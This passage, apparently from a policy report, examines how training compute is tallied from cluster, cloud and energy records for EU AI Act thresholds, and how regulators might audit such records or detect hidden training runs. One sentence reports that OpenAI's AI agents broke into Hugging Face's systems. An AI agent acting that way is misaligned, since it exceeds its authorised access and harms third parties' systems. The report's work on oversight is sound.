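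A biology project has published a breakdown of this kind for its own runs. Kalinin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells*, trained models that predict what a microscope image would look like if the cells carried fluorescent labels. They used a Slurm cluster at Biohub, a research institute in San Francisco, and logged their training attempts in Weights & Biases, a service for tracking experiments. By 5 August 2026 the log held 309 attempts:

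| State in the experiment log | Accelerator-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | 15,122.7 | 86.4% |
| Crashed | 1,282.9 | 7.3% |
| Failed | 444.8 | 2.5% |
| Still running | 656.0 | 3.7% |
| Total | 17,506.4 | 100% |

Counting the first row and dropping the next two would be unreliable, because "finished" means only that the logging program closed cleanly. When Kalinin and colleagues compared the log with each run's planned length and with Slurm's accounting data, they found runs that had stopped early, some because they were cancelled or reached their time limit. The total also includes hours from runs that later runs replaced, and these could be in any row. A crashed run may have left a checkpoint that a later run used, so its hours may count.

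The crashed and failed runs make up about 10% of the total, so misclassifying all of them would use up about a third of the Commission's margin. That matters, but assigning hours to models is a bigger problem for this project. The team trained 48 models, not counting any side experiments, because it used four kinds of model to predict four cell structures with three training sets. A threshold report would need a separate total for each model, with the hours broken down by chip type because the cluster had six types of accelerator.

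Another 839 jobs ran trained models to make predictions, using 5,584.7 accelerator-hours. The Commission would exclude these hours if the predictions were for evaluation, as most presumably were. Kalinin and colleagues give about 23,091 accelerator-hours for training and prediction together, and call this a lower bound. They could no longer search an old workspace in the experiment log, and their count left out jobs submitted by other users, as well as evaluation and preparation jobs whose names didn't identify them as such.

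Even if every training hour had been on an H100 at its 16-bit peak, all 48 models and the side experiments together would have used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which is tiny by the standards of the law. A research group's bookkeeping also doesn't show how a large AI company keeps its records. But the researchers could give only a minimum, even though they were examining their own recent work and had both the scheduler's data and the experiment log.

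### Idle and shared chips

Idle chips perform no operations, so an unused reservation adds nothing to a compute total under any of these rules. But the records still include the idle hours, so the developer must exclude them unless its average utilisation figure already accounts for them. The reservation also costs money, so it might still count towards a separate cost threshold.

Some idle time occurs within jobs. Suppose a job holds four GPUs and runs one experiment on each, and the experiments finish after four, five, six and ten hours. The GPUs are in use for a total of 25 GPU-hours, but the scheduler records 40 because the job holds all four until the last experiment ends. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), a study of methods for detecting unusual graphs, reports A100-hours that explicitly include resources left idle at the end of jobs with several experiments.

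The same study uses a separate unit, "GPU-run-hours", for GPUs shared by up to four runs. It is the sum of the individual run times. Four runs that share a GPU for ten hours add up to 40 GPU-run-hours, but the scheduler allocated only ten GPU-hours. Using the 40 in the hardware formula with the chip's overall utilisation would overstate the compute by a factor of four, and the error grows with the number of runs sharing the GPU. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* also gives no total for the rows of its main experiments, because they mix estimates with measurements.

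When programs share a chip, the utilisation reading covers all of them together, so a developer who knows the chip's correct hours still can't tell how to divide them among the programs. The developer can run the programs on separate hardware, which may slow communication between them, or count each program's operations from its model's design.

### Several activities in one job

Many training programs pause periodically to test the model on data it hasn't seen. The Commission excludes this evaluation if it is purely diagnostic, but the job's recorded hours include it because it runs within the training job on the same chips. If the invented three-day job stopped for ten minutes every six hours, evaluation would take two of its 72 hours, or 1,024 GPU-hours. Counting those hours would overstate the total by less than 3%, so the developer would gain little by separating them.

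Reinforcement learning hours are harder to classify, because the same chips sometimes alternate between generating attempts and learning from them. The Commission's general rule covers both activities, so their hours can be counted together as long as the utilisation figure is an average over both. But the job may also train a value function, and the Commission excludes that training from the count.

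If the value function is as large as the main model, with P parameters, each token takes about 2P operations to generate, 6P to train the main model on and another 6P to train the value function on. These figures exclude the scoring of answers and apply if the program trains on every token once. The chips perform 14P operations per token, but only the 8P for generation and for training the main model count, so an estimate from machine hours would be 75% too high for this phase.

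The effect on the recorded total depends on how much reinforcement learning the developer does. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1 used about 20% of its compute for post-training, the training that follows the main run. If a developer spent 20% of its recorded compute on reinforcement learning of the kind just described, the value function would account for about 9% of the recorded total. That error is tolerable within a 30% margin, but it would be serious if reinforcement learning grew to half of all training. Some methods avoid the problem because they don't use a value function.

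### Labels that would make attribution possible

Balamurugan and Bush could identify 903 of the roughly 500,000 jobs in the Kempner cluster's records, which shows that ordinary scheduler data can be a poor guide to what a job did.

Most of the other 499,000 jobs were probably something else, so the figure doesn't show that they were unidentifiable. It can't serve as a failure rate, because nobody knows how many jobs of the right kind the search missed. It also concerns running finished models, not training them. A training run near a legal threshold would be much easier to notice than any of those jobs, because few other jobs occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks. Noticing the run still wouldn't establish which model it produced or whether the developer kept the result.

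Three additions to each job record would settle most of the cases above. One is an identifier for the model the job was working on. Slurm already lets users attach a free-text comment to a job, so operators can record the identifier without new software if all users follow a rule for entering it.

The second is checkpoint lineage, a record of the checkpoint each job started from and the checkpoints it saved. An auditor could start with the released model and work backwards. All training on that path counts, up to the checkpoint that the next job loaded. Lost hours and abandoned branches are off the path. A merged model has several paths leading to it. Datasets need similar links, connecting each job that generated private synthetic data to every model trained on that data.

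The third is a phase label, such as "pre-training", "generation", "evaluation" or "reward-model training". Each label needs a start and end time because one job can switch between activities hundreds of times. When two programs run on a chip at once, as with the value function, phase labels don't help and the developer has to count operations instead.

With these labels, producing the itemised report that Casper and colleagues want would mostly mean grouping jobs, and the same records could yield a total under any of the three sets of rules. Developers would have to supply the labels, since the operator usually can't see what a job is for, and they would have to start at the beginning of a project. The Commission expects an estimate before the main pre-training run starts, and by then a developer may already have generated much of its synthetic data in unlabelled jobs.

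## How is compute added up when training is split across jobs, machines and operators?

A developer may split one training run into many jobs, use several types of chip or rent from several operators. Other organisations may then train the model further. Even if every job is labelled, somebody has to add up their compute, and the records may be in several databases that describe hardware differently.

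### One run, many jobs

Job time limits alone can split one training run into dozens of jobs. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, stops jobs after 24 hours, so a 60-day run there would leave at least 60 job records. LUMI in Finland allows 48 hours on its standard partition, and Snellius, the Dutch national supercomputer, allows 120. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues, 2026) reports these limits and describes training a single language model on all three machines.

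Splitting a run doesn't change its total compute, as long as each stretch of machine time is counted once. The sum uses the hours each job actually ran. Palanciyan and colleagues also projected a longer run on LUMI and Snellius, in which the Snellius share came to 16 jobs, each with four H100s and an eight-hour limit. The jobs would run four at a time for 26.5 hours, using 424 GPU-hours. Counting all 16 at their full eight hours gives 512 GPU-hours, 21% too many, because the last four would end early.

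Failures make it harder to find every record. Asking sacct for duplicates returns the earlier attempts of a requeued job, but it can also return records of unrelated jobs. According to Debian's copy of the sacct manual, if a centre resets its job numbers, several jobs can share one number, and users can tell them apart by submission time. But requeueing also changes the submission time, so an auditor has to check the user, project account and job name to find out whether two records with the same number are attempts at one job or unrelated jobs.

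Job steps cause the opposite problem, since adding them to the record for the whole job counts the same chips twice. Adding only the steps isn't safe either, because they can leave out GPUs that the job reserved. Suppose the invented 512-GPU job kept 64 GPUs in reserve in case a node failed, and its training program ran on the other 448. The step record would show 32,256 GPU-hours and the main record 36,864. Either figure gives the right number of operations if the utilisation is averaged over the same GPUs, so the developer needs to know which GPUs its average covers.

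*Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (Shen and Li, 2026), a small academic study, compared ways of training "looped" language models, which pass data through the same layers several times. Its last set of experiments had 36 runs, each on one Nvidia A800 GPU. A reboot interrupted eight of the runs, which resumed as new processes, so the log holds 44 records. The records add up to 627 GPU-hours, including 624 for training itself. An auditor who mistook the 44 records for 44 runs would still get the right total but put the average run at 14.2 hours instead of 17.4. The total would be wrong only if the auditor discarded the second record of each interrupted run as a duplicate.

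Some of Shen and Li's earlier runs started from a checkpoint that another run had saved. Shen and Li include the shared training in the compute for each run that used it, but count it only once in the study's total. Operators reporting against a threshold need to make the same distinction. If two models share 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training and then receive another 1 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁴, their cumulative totals are 7 × 10²⁴ and 8 × 10²⁴. These are the right figures for the law, which applies to each model separately. But their sum is 6 × 10²⁴ more than the 9 × 10²⁴ operations the machines performed, because it counts the shared pre-training twice.

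Shen and Li also declined to add their 624 hours to an earlier subtotal of 577. The 624 hours cover only training updates, whereas the earlier figure includes evaluation and, in many records, the time to load the software. A company that changed its logging system halfway through a project would have the same difficulty adding up its hours.

### One run, different chips

Accelerator-hours on different chips can't go into one total until the developer has converted them into operations. Suppose a run uses 1,000 H100s at 50% utilisation and 1,000 A100s at 20%. In trillions of FLOP/s, they deliver:

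H100s: 1,000 × 989 × 0.50 = 494,500

A100s: 1,000 × 312 × 0.20 = 62,400

Together: 556,900

A developer might instead multiply the average peak, 650.5, by the average utilisation, 35%, and by 2,000 chips. That gives about 455,000, which is 18% too low because the calculation applies the same utilisation to every chip, when the faster chips have higher utilisation.

The shortcut can also overstate compute. With the H100s at 20% and the A100s at 50%, the true figure is about 354,000, but the shortcut still gives 455,000, 29% too high. This can easily happen when fast chips have to wait for slow ones. In one of Palanciyan and colleagues' tests, the H100s at Snellius finished their share 127 seconds before the AMD chips at LUMI and sat idle for 75% of each phase. Giving Snellius more data per step cut the idle time to 8%.

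In its guidelines, the European Commission tells developers with mixed hardware to average the chips' peak performance, weighted by the number of units of each type. In the example, this gives 650.5 trillion FLOP/s, which is correct. But the Commission asks only for the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" and doesn't explain how to average it across chip types. The formula works only if each type's utilisation is weighted by its share of total peak performance, which gives 42.8% here instead of 35%.

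Weighting by the number of units also ignores how long each type ran. The Commission has developers start a new calculation when the number of units changes, but read literally, this rule does not cover a change of chip that leaves the number the same. Suppose a developer trains on 2,000 A100s for 20 days, then replaces them with 2,000 H100s for 10 days. Averaging the two peaks by number of units gives 650.5 trillion FLOP/s per unit, but the average over time is about 538 trillion. At equal utilisation, the first figure overstates the compute by 21%. A careful developer would also start a new calculation when the chips change.

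It is simpler to total each chip type separately:

C = T₁ × H₁ × U₁ + T₂ × H₂ × U₂ + …

T is the total accelerator-time on one chip type, in seconds, H is that type's peak throughput, and U is its average utilisation. Job records give T directly, even if the number of chips running varied. Each chip type needs its own term, and so does each number format if the format changes during the run.

The peak must also match whatever the operator counts as one device. A node at LUMI or Frontier contains four AMD MI250X accelerators, but each consists of two dies that software treats as separate GPUs, so the node appears to have eight devices. Multiplying eight by the peak of a whole MI250X would double the result.

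### One run at several sites

Developers spread runs over several data centres because one site may lack the power or the chips. Renting a large block of GPUs in a single cloud region is often infeasible, according to *CrossPipe* (2025), a paper on scheduling such runs. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) lists GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models trained in more than one data centre, though neither developer has published the distances between the sites.

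*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes the largest published set-up, a cluster of over 100,000 GPUs in several neighbouring buildings joined by one fast network. It is meant for models with 70 to 900 billion active parameters. The software trains several copies of the model at once on different data, spread across the buildings. Each copy stays within one building because the chips working on it need the fastest links. One building's records therefore look like those of a complete training run but cover only part of the data. Adding up the buildings' compute should be easy if one operator runs them all. If the GPUs were H100s at 40% utilisation, the whole cluster would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 70 hours.

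Experiments over longer distances have been much smaller. *GeoPipe* (2025) used 64 Huawei Ascend accelerators across three data centres. Palanciyan and colleagues trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 4 H100s at Snellius and 8 AMD devices at each of LUMI and Frontier, with the sites up to 7,400 km apart.

In ordinary training, copies of the model exchange results after every step, which is impractical over long distances. Palanciyan and colleagues had each site train its own copy for 100 steps and then send the accumulated changes to a server. The server averaged them, giving more weight to sites that had processed more tokens, and returned an updated model. Kryś and colleagues report that such methods often cut the need for synchronisation by a factor of 500.

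The three supercomputers share no scheduler or file system, so the run's hours are in three separate Slurm databases. A ledger of training data connects the sites. A coordinating program divided the data into blocks and leased them to the sites, and each site had to save a checkpoint before marking its blocks as finished. In a run of 23.8 hours, Frontier completed 1,181 blocks, LUMI 649 and Snellius 215, which add up to the coordinator's total of 2,045. Those blocks contain about 4.3 billion tokens, and training on them took roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the 6PD formula.

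The ledger also prevented double counting after failures. Frontier's first job failed while it held nine blocks, and the coordinator reassigned five of them to LUMI and four to Frontier's next job. Counting the blocks assigned to each site, instead of those it finished, would give a total of 2,070 and count 25 blocks twice. The Slurm databases don't link the failed Frontier job to the LUMI job that took over part of its work.

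This is good evidence that a developer can sum an architecture-based count across independent sites. However, the site counts and the total both appear to come from the coordinator's own ledger, without independent confirmation from the sites. It is weaker evidence about hardware records, because Palanciyan and colleagues don't add up accelerator-hours by site, and a hardware-based total would also need a utilisation figure for each site.

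That figure would have to allow for time spent exchanging results. With 100 steps between exchanges, each round took 348 seconds, including 112 seconds when the chips did no training while data was sent and checkpoints were saved. If a developer measured utilisation only while the chips were computing but multiplied it by the length of the whole round, it would overstate its compute by 47%, just outside the Commission's margin. With 2,000 steps between exchanges, the error would be 3%.

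Long-distance training may also make compute a less reliable indicator of capability, because a count of operations doesn't show any resulting loss in model quality. After training on the same number of tokens, the three-site model predicted text less well than a model trained at one site, with a perplexity of 34.7 against 28.2 (lower is better).

In all these cases, one organisation coordinates the run and can collect the figures. Kryś and colleagues call this distributed training, and reserve "decentralised" for runs that have no central coordinator and use computers contributed by a community. Projects have trained models of about 10 billion parameters on GPUs on different continents, and *Agora* (2026) presents a system for pre-training over the internet that people can join without permission. Kryś and colleagues report that, as of mid-2025, no project had completely removed central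 control. If one did, the Commission could no longer treat the coordinator as the provider, as it usually does for consortia. Many contributors' machines would also lack an accounting system.

### Different phases at different operators

A developer may pre-train a model at one cloud company, run reinforcement learning at another, and generate training data by sending requests to a third company's model. The table shows a hypothetical example.

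| Phase | Who runs the machines | What the developer knows | Compute (10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | cloud company A | 6.0 million H100-hours at 40% of 16-bit peak | 8.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | cloud company B | 3.0 million A100-hours at 25% of 16-bit peak | 0.84 |
| Private synthetic data | AI company C, through its paid interface | 4 trillion tokens read and written | 0.80, if C's model has 100 billion active parameters |
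| Total | | | 10.19 |

The model is above the European threshold, but none of the three companies performed 10²⁵ operations for it. Company A could work out only about 84% of the total even if it knew the utilisation. Company C might not know that its customer was training a model.

The last row is the hardest to calculate. Company C bills by the token, so the developer has no figures for chips, hours or utilisation to put into the hardware formula. It can multiply the tokens by two operations per active parameter, but companies rarely publish the size of their closed models. If C's model has 50 billion active parameters instead of 100 billion, the total falls by about 4%, to 9.79 × 10²⁴. That difference is well within the permitted error, but it means the developer need not notify yet.

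The European Commission's rule on private synthetic data makes no exception for data generated on someone else's machines. The Commission asks developers to describe how they approximated any figures they lacked, which would include a guess at C's model size. Approximation is harder for a developer that buys a finished dataset, because it may not know how many samples the seller generated and discarded, which the Commission also counts.

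### Successive organisations

Many companies start from a model that somebody else has trained. If the original developer does the further training or pays another firm to do it, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and the compute counts toward the same total. A firm that modifies the model on its own behalf is a "downstream modifier". It becomes the provider of the modified model if the change is large enough, and the Commission's indicative threshold is more than a third of the original model's training compute.

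The limit is relative because further training takes more compute on a larger model. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on a given dataset takes about ten times as many operations as training one with 40 billion. Under a fixed limit, someone modifying a large model could exceed the limit with a change that would stay below it on a small model.

A third of the estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A modifier would need about 9 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation to exceed that threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the one-third threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

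If the modifier can't be expected to know the original compute and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces it with the threshold for the model's class:

| Original model | Limit for the modification if the original compute is unknown |
|---|---|
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Other general-purpose model | a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |

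The fallback is usually stricter than the main test because most models in each class used more compute than the threshold. If a model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train but nobody could estimate that figure, its modifiers would become providers after using about a quarter as much compute as under the main test. Modifiers therefore have good reason to ask the original developer for its compute figure.

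A modifier that passes the limit has to document only its modification. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission. The operator's records would support the compute figure for the modification, but the figure for the original model has to come from its developer or be estimated from the model's published size and data. If both figures carry the permitted 30% error, any reported ratio between about 18% and 62% could be on the wrong side of the one-third limit.

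It can be unclear who modified a model. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an online service but keep control of the machines and the accounting records. The Commission would decide case by case and suggests that control over the model's parameters may be an important factor.

The guidelines also don't address a model that passes the threshold only because of a modification too small to meet the indicative one-third test. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another continues training it with 2 × 10²⁴. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the threshold, but the first company's model was below it, and the second company added only 22% of the original compute, so it isn't a provider under the test. Nor do the guidelines explain whether a third company should compare its compute with that of the first model or the modified one.

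### Linking the records

The least demanding remedy is for the developer to issue a unique code for each run, which each operator would store with the job or rental. Slurm's job numbers can't serve this purpose because they can repeat even within one centre. To prevent double counting, each entry would also need the operator's name, the chip type, and start and end times in a common time zone, since times in different databases can differ by hours. Palanciyan and colleagues' coordinator similarly counts each block of training data only once, for the site that finished it.

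A single operator can't learn anything about the model from a random code, but two operators that compared codes would discover that they share a customer. The developer has to apply the code, so regulators can use it to group declared work but not to find work the developer left unlabelled.

Having the developer add up the compute fits the law better than any alternative, because the developer owes the report and is usually the only party with a contract with every operator. It would collect hours by chip type from each operator, apply the right peak performance and utilisation, and add the results, as in the table of phases above. It would also need to avoid counting the same hours twice. If company A rents GPUs from company D and lets them to the developer, both companies may hold records of the same GPUs. The developer should count the hours recorded by the company that billed it, here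 A, and use D's records only to check them.

The developer should agree on record-keeping with each operator before training starts. A rental contract could require the operator to keep usage records by chip type for a fixed period and hand them over in an agreed format. Supercomputing centres could put the same terms in their allocation agreements. Otherwise, a developer that needs records from four companies two years later may find that one has deleted them and another has only invoices.

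The consolidated total will be too low if the developer leaves something out, whether by mistake or on purpose. Kryś and colleagues call dividing a training run among cloud providers to avoid oversight "compute structuring", by analogy with splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. Splitting a run doesn't reduce the developer's legal total, but it can prevent any operator from noticing that the total is large. Kryś and colleagues consider compute structuring more feasible than before, but are uncertain how likely anyone is to try it. They expect it to be hard to detect unless cloud providers share information.

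Ansari compares customer checks in cloud computing with those in finance. He describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Each provider could do this alone. A further step would be for providers to send their totals to a common body, which would add them up by customer. Banks already do something similar under an American law that allows them to share information about suspected money laundering with one another.

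Such a sum would be hard to interpret. Unlike bank transfers, which are already in money, chip-hours have to be converted into operations using a utilisation figure the cloud company may not have. The sum would also cover everything a customer did, including serving finished models to the public. A company that holds 100,000 H100s for a month at 40% utilisation performs about 10²⁶ operations, so the largest developers would trigger the warning constantly. A regulator would learn more from the exchange about a smaller company that had never reported a large model but whose rentals at three providers added up to enough for one.

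Customer names are also unreliable for matching records. In the table of phases, the cloud records for the synthetic data would be in company C's name. A research consortium may hold its allocations under several institutions, and a company may rent through subsidiaries. Resold capacity could be counted twice unless each provider marked which hours it had resold to another provider. A run identifier would solve much of this for declared runs, but not for the undeclared runs that the exchange is meant to find.

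Privacy is a serious objection to sharing totals directly between operators, because several large cloud companies also develop AI models and would learn how much compute their competitors were buying. Operators should send the totals to a regulator or another neutral body instead. The AI Act already requires the European Commission to keep confidential the business information it obtains in supervision, though the Act's information-request article does not let it demand these totals from operators. Monthly totals by customer and chip type would be enough, so operators could withhold job names and the names of individual users.

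Jurisdiction limits an exchange more than it limits consolidation. Palanciyan and colleagues' run left records in the Netherlands, Finland and the United States, and no single regulator could order all three centres to produce them. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe a similar obstacle for American officials. They write that tracing chips owned by foreign companies may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, because it requires access to company records and possibly inspections abroad. They also list audits of the capacity that cloud companies supply to customers, which would face the same obstacle overseas.

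The AI Act applies to any developer whose model reaches the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Developers outside the EU must generally appoint a representative there before putting a model on that market. The Commission can ask a developer for its usage records from an American or Asian data centre, and the developer can get them as a customer if the operator has kept them.

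## How far can a regulator trust operators' records?

A total built from operators' records can be wrong even if the developer adds it up correctly. A regulator has four things to check in a record, and a record that passes three of the checks can still be misleading.

| Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Is the record authentic? | An administrator changes 4,096 GPUs to 2,048 |
| Is the set complete? | The operator hands over the jobs from January to March, but the run continued into April |
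| Does it describe this model? | One entry covers a 90-day rental that the developer used for training and for serving customers |
| Is the operator independent? | The developer's own infrastructure team keeps the database |

Usually only the developer can say which model a job belonged to, so labels for models and phases are no more reliable than the developer that supplies them.

### Who could change a record

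Heim and colleagues consider it very difficult or impossible for customers to alter a cloud company's billing data. Invoices are also hard to falsify because a developer won't pay for hours it didn't get, and the cloud company won't leave out hours it can charge for. A false invoice would require either collusion between them or forgery by the developer, which the cloud company could expose if it agreed to answer the regulator's questions. Records of how busy the chips were are less protected, because a reserved cluster costs the same however much it is used, and neither party loses money if those records are wrong.

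When a developer owns its data centre, the same company trains the model, keeps the accounting database and files the report, so there is no invoice or second party to check the report against. Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that the most advanced AI research was taking place at or with the largest computing companies, and they want rules for cloud companies to cover in-house operators too. Such rules could require the infrastructure team to keep records, but wouldn't make that team independent. A cloud company in an exclusive partnership with a developer is not fully independent either.

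In-house records still have some value. Engineers use them to divide scarce chips between teams, so a company that falsified them would have to mislead its own staff or keep a second set, and several people would probably know. Erben and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers at developers and cloud companies. Article 87 of the AI Act already applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act.

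An outside auditor could provide the missing independence, but only with enough access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the limits on an outside investigation at OpenAI, after the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed beforehand. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigation did not measure compute, but an auditor working under similar terms who saw only the job records the developer selected couldn't tell whether any were missing.

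Inspectors who visit the machines can still be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald cite a 2026 American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle AI chips to China. According to their account, non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers stood in for machines that had already left, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment works.

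### Missing records and missing chips

Sites can purge old job records or never store them, so authentic records may be incomplete. The Slurm scheduler normally numbers jobs in order, so a long gap in the numbers can reveal deletions, but not work that bypassed the scheduler.

If a regulator knows how many chips an operator has, it can apply a stronger test by multiplying that number by the hours in the period and asking the operator to account for the total, including repairs and idle time. For example, 20,000 H100s provide 43.2 million GPU-hours in 90 days. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation needs about 7.0 million GPU-hours, or 16% of the total. If the records account for 95% of the hours, the remaining 2.2 million are too few for such a run. With 200,000 H100s, the remaining 5% would be 21.6 million hours, enough for three such runs. To rule out a hidden run of this size, large operators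 therefore have to account for a larger share of their hours than small ones.

This test fails if the regulator doesn't know about some of the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce international AI agreements, summarises what Epoch AI has found from public sources. Epoch AI identified facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, so a government with access to sales records and informants could find more.

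A training run can reach the European threshold in a fairly small facility. About 3,250 H100s would reach it in 90 days at 40% utilisation. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100s with about 10 megawatts, so 3,250 would need a little over 3 megawatts. Satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones.

### Checking a declared figure with the cloud company

Heim and colleagues describe two ways for a cloud company to estimate how much compute a customer had available:

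- A theoretical estimate multiplies the chips' peak performance by the rental time and an assumed utilisation, so billing data is enough.
- An empirical estimate uses measurements, such as the chips' own activity counters, memory traffic, traffic between nodes or power draw.

For the rental of 4,096 H100s for 90 days, the theoretical estimate is 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at an assumed utilisation of 40%. If telemetry shows an average utilisation of 30%, the empirical estimate is 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Heim and colleagues treat both as upper bounds for any one model, since the customer may also have done other work.

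The theoretical estimate may not be a true upper bound. If the chips ran at 50% of peak, the customer performed 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds that estimate. Only the figure at full peak, 3.2 × 10²⁵, is a safe ceiling, and only for 16-bit arithmetic. That ceiling also covers just one rental, and the same training run may have continued elsewhere. For this reason, Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to record the rate of computing as well as the total. The rate would reveal a customer that holds enough chips to reach a threshold in three months but leaves after one.

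Avellar and Grunewald turn the idea into a procedure they call a compute provisioning audit. They wrote it for the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls and might one day limit how much compute foreign cloud companies with American chips may sell to certain customers. The cloud company carries out every step:

1. It collects its allocation logs and its billing or usage records for the period, links them to each customer, and adds telemetry where it has any.
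2. It calculates each customer's compute with the hardware-based formula. If it can't measure utilisation, it applies a default to the billed accelerator-hours or infers the compute from power consumption.
3. It adds up the jobs for each customer and checks the result against the total billed accelerator-hours.
4. Twice a year, it reports each customer's total to BIS or an accredited auditor, with the supporting records.

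The check in step 3 is weaker than the word "audit" suggests. It compares the company's job records with its own bills, so it would catch lost jobs and arithmetic errors but not chips that the company left out of both. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as medium and acknowledge that most of their proposals depend to some degree on trusting the companies.

The proposal doesn't include a value for the default utilisation. A company close to a sales limit would want a low value, so BIS would have to set the default. No single default would suit every customer.

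The procedure has two further drawbacks for the European threshold. It gives totals for each customer rather than each model, and it reports only every six months, which is too slow to check a notification due within two weeks.

### What agreement between methods can reveal

A regulator can also compare a developer's hardware-based and architecture-based estimates. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between the two, or a mismatch with other information the developer has disclosed, as evidence of non-compliance.

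A tenfold limit on the gap between the architecture-based estimate and the one from machine records catches very little underreporting near a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and a developer used 6 × 10²⁵, but left most of its training tokens out of the architecture-based estimate, which came to 9 × 10²⁴. If its machine records correctly implied 6 × 10²⁵, the gap would be less than sevenfold and the developer would pass. A developer could use almost 10²⁶ FLOP, report just below 10²⁵, and stay within the limit.

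The Commission's 30% margin implies a much tighter test. If the true figure is within 30% of both estimates, the larger can be at most 1.3 ÷ 0.7, or 1.86, times the smaller. A wider gap means that at least one estimate breaks the accuracy rule. It doesn't prove dishonesty, since NVIDIA's own software overcounted one model's operations threefold by mistake. Even a small gap can matter close to the threshold, because estimates of 9 × 10²⁴ and 1.1 × 10²⁵ agree well but only the larger requires a notification.

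Agreement between two compute estimates is weak evidence of accurate reporting when both come from the developer. Erben and colleagues concede that comparing them can't detect fraudulent reporting. If the developer calculates utilisation from its token count, the two estimates will always match.

Another suggestion is for the regulator to estimate training compute from a model's test results, using scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as its training compute grows. This would require no secret information. But training methods keep improving, so a recent model can do as well as an older one that used far more compute. The method is suitable for spot checks on models that operators report as far below the threshold, but not for deciding close cases.

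### Energy as a third source

The energy check on machine hours that Erben and colleagues suggest is attractive because the utility company has its own meter.

At one kilowatt per H100, including the rest of the server and the cooling, a run of 7.0 million GPU-hours uses 7 gigawatt-hours. If the data centre actually needs 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the same energy is enough for only 5.4 million GPU-hours. A reasonable mistake about power per chip can use up most of the Commission's margin.

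The source of the energy figure also matters. A utility's meter covers a whole building, including other customers' work. A developer's own figure may just be its GPU-hours multiplied by the chips' rated power, and converting that back into hours returns the number the developer started with. A facility's power consumption also doesn't identify the work being done. Ansari notes that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation.

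One researcher tried to estimate operations directly from power rather than from hours, on a machine with two V100s. The method subtracts the power the chips draw when idle, then divides the remaining energy by the energy each operation typically takes. The researcher ran 88 small training set-ups, used two thirds to calibrate the method and tested it on the rest. The median error was 12.9% with power alone. Adding memory traffic and traffic between the chips to the formula raised the error to 15.1%, while a small neural network that used all three signals lowered it to 10.4%.

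Those errors are well within 30%, but they come from cooperative runs. When the researcher altered the training programs to mislead the estimator, the median error rose to about 25%, and the worst estimate undercounted the operations by 41%. An error that large would make a run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP look like 9.4 × 10²⁴. All the runs used 16-bit numbers. An 8-bit operation takes less energy, so unless the regulator recalibrated the method, a developer that switched to 8-bit numbers would appear to have performed fewer operations than it had. Nobody knows yet whether the method works on thousands of chips.

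### Recognising training from the outside

Most experiments with telemetry are designed to identify what kind of work a chip is doing, not to measure how much. Researchers train a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, on readings from known jobs. Heim and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment that used data from the MIT SuperCloud. Two newer experiments are reported in Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) and Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). In the table, "inference" means running a finished model.

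| | MIT SuperCloud classifier | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | classify AI jobs across ten model designs | training or not | training, inference or non-AI work |
| Hardware | one research cluster | nine Nvidia GPU models, up to eight GPUs at a time | one H200 |
| Data | readings from a set of over 3,000 jobs | 1,404 runs, nine software readings a second apart | 930 five-second recordings from a probe on the power cables |
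| Accuracy | 95% | 98.2% | 97% |
| Detection of the hardest disguise | no result | about 43% | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |

The 95% figure is the least relevant to a regulator. Heim and colleagues caution that researchers mostly generated the data behind such figures by running the jobs themselves on few kinds of hardware, so the jobs were more uniform than a cloud company's would be. They also think a 5% error rate may be too high if each false alarm means reporting a customer to the authorities.

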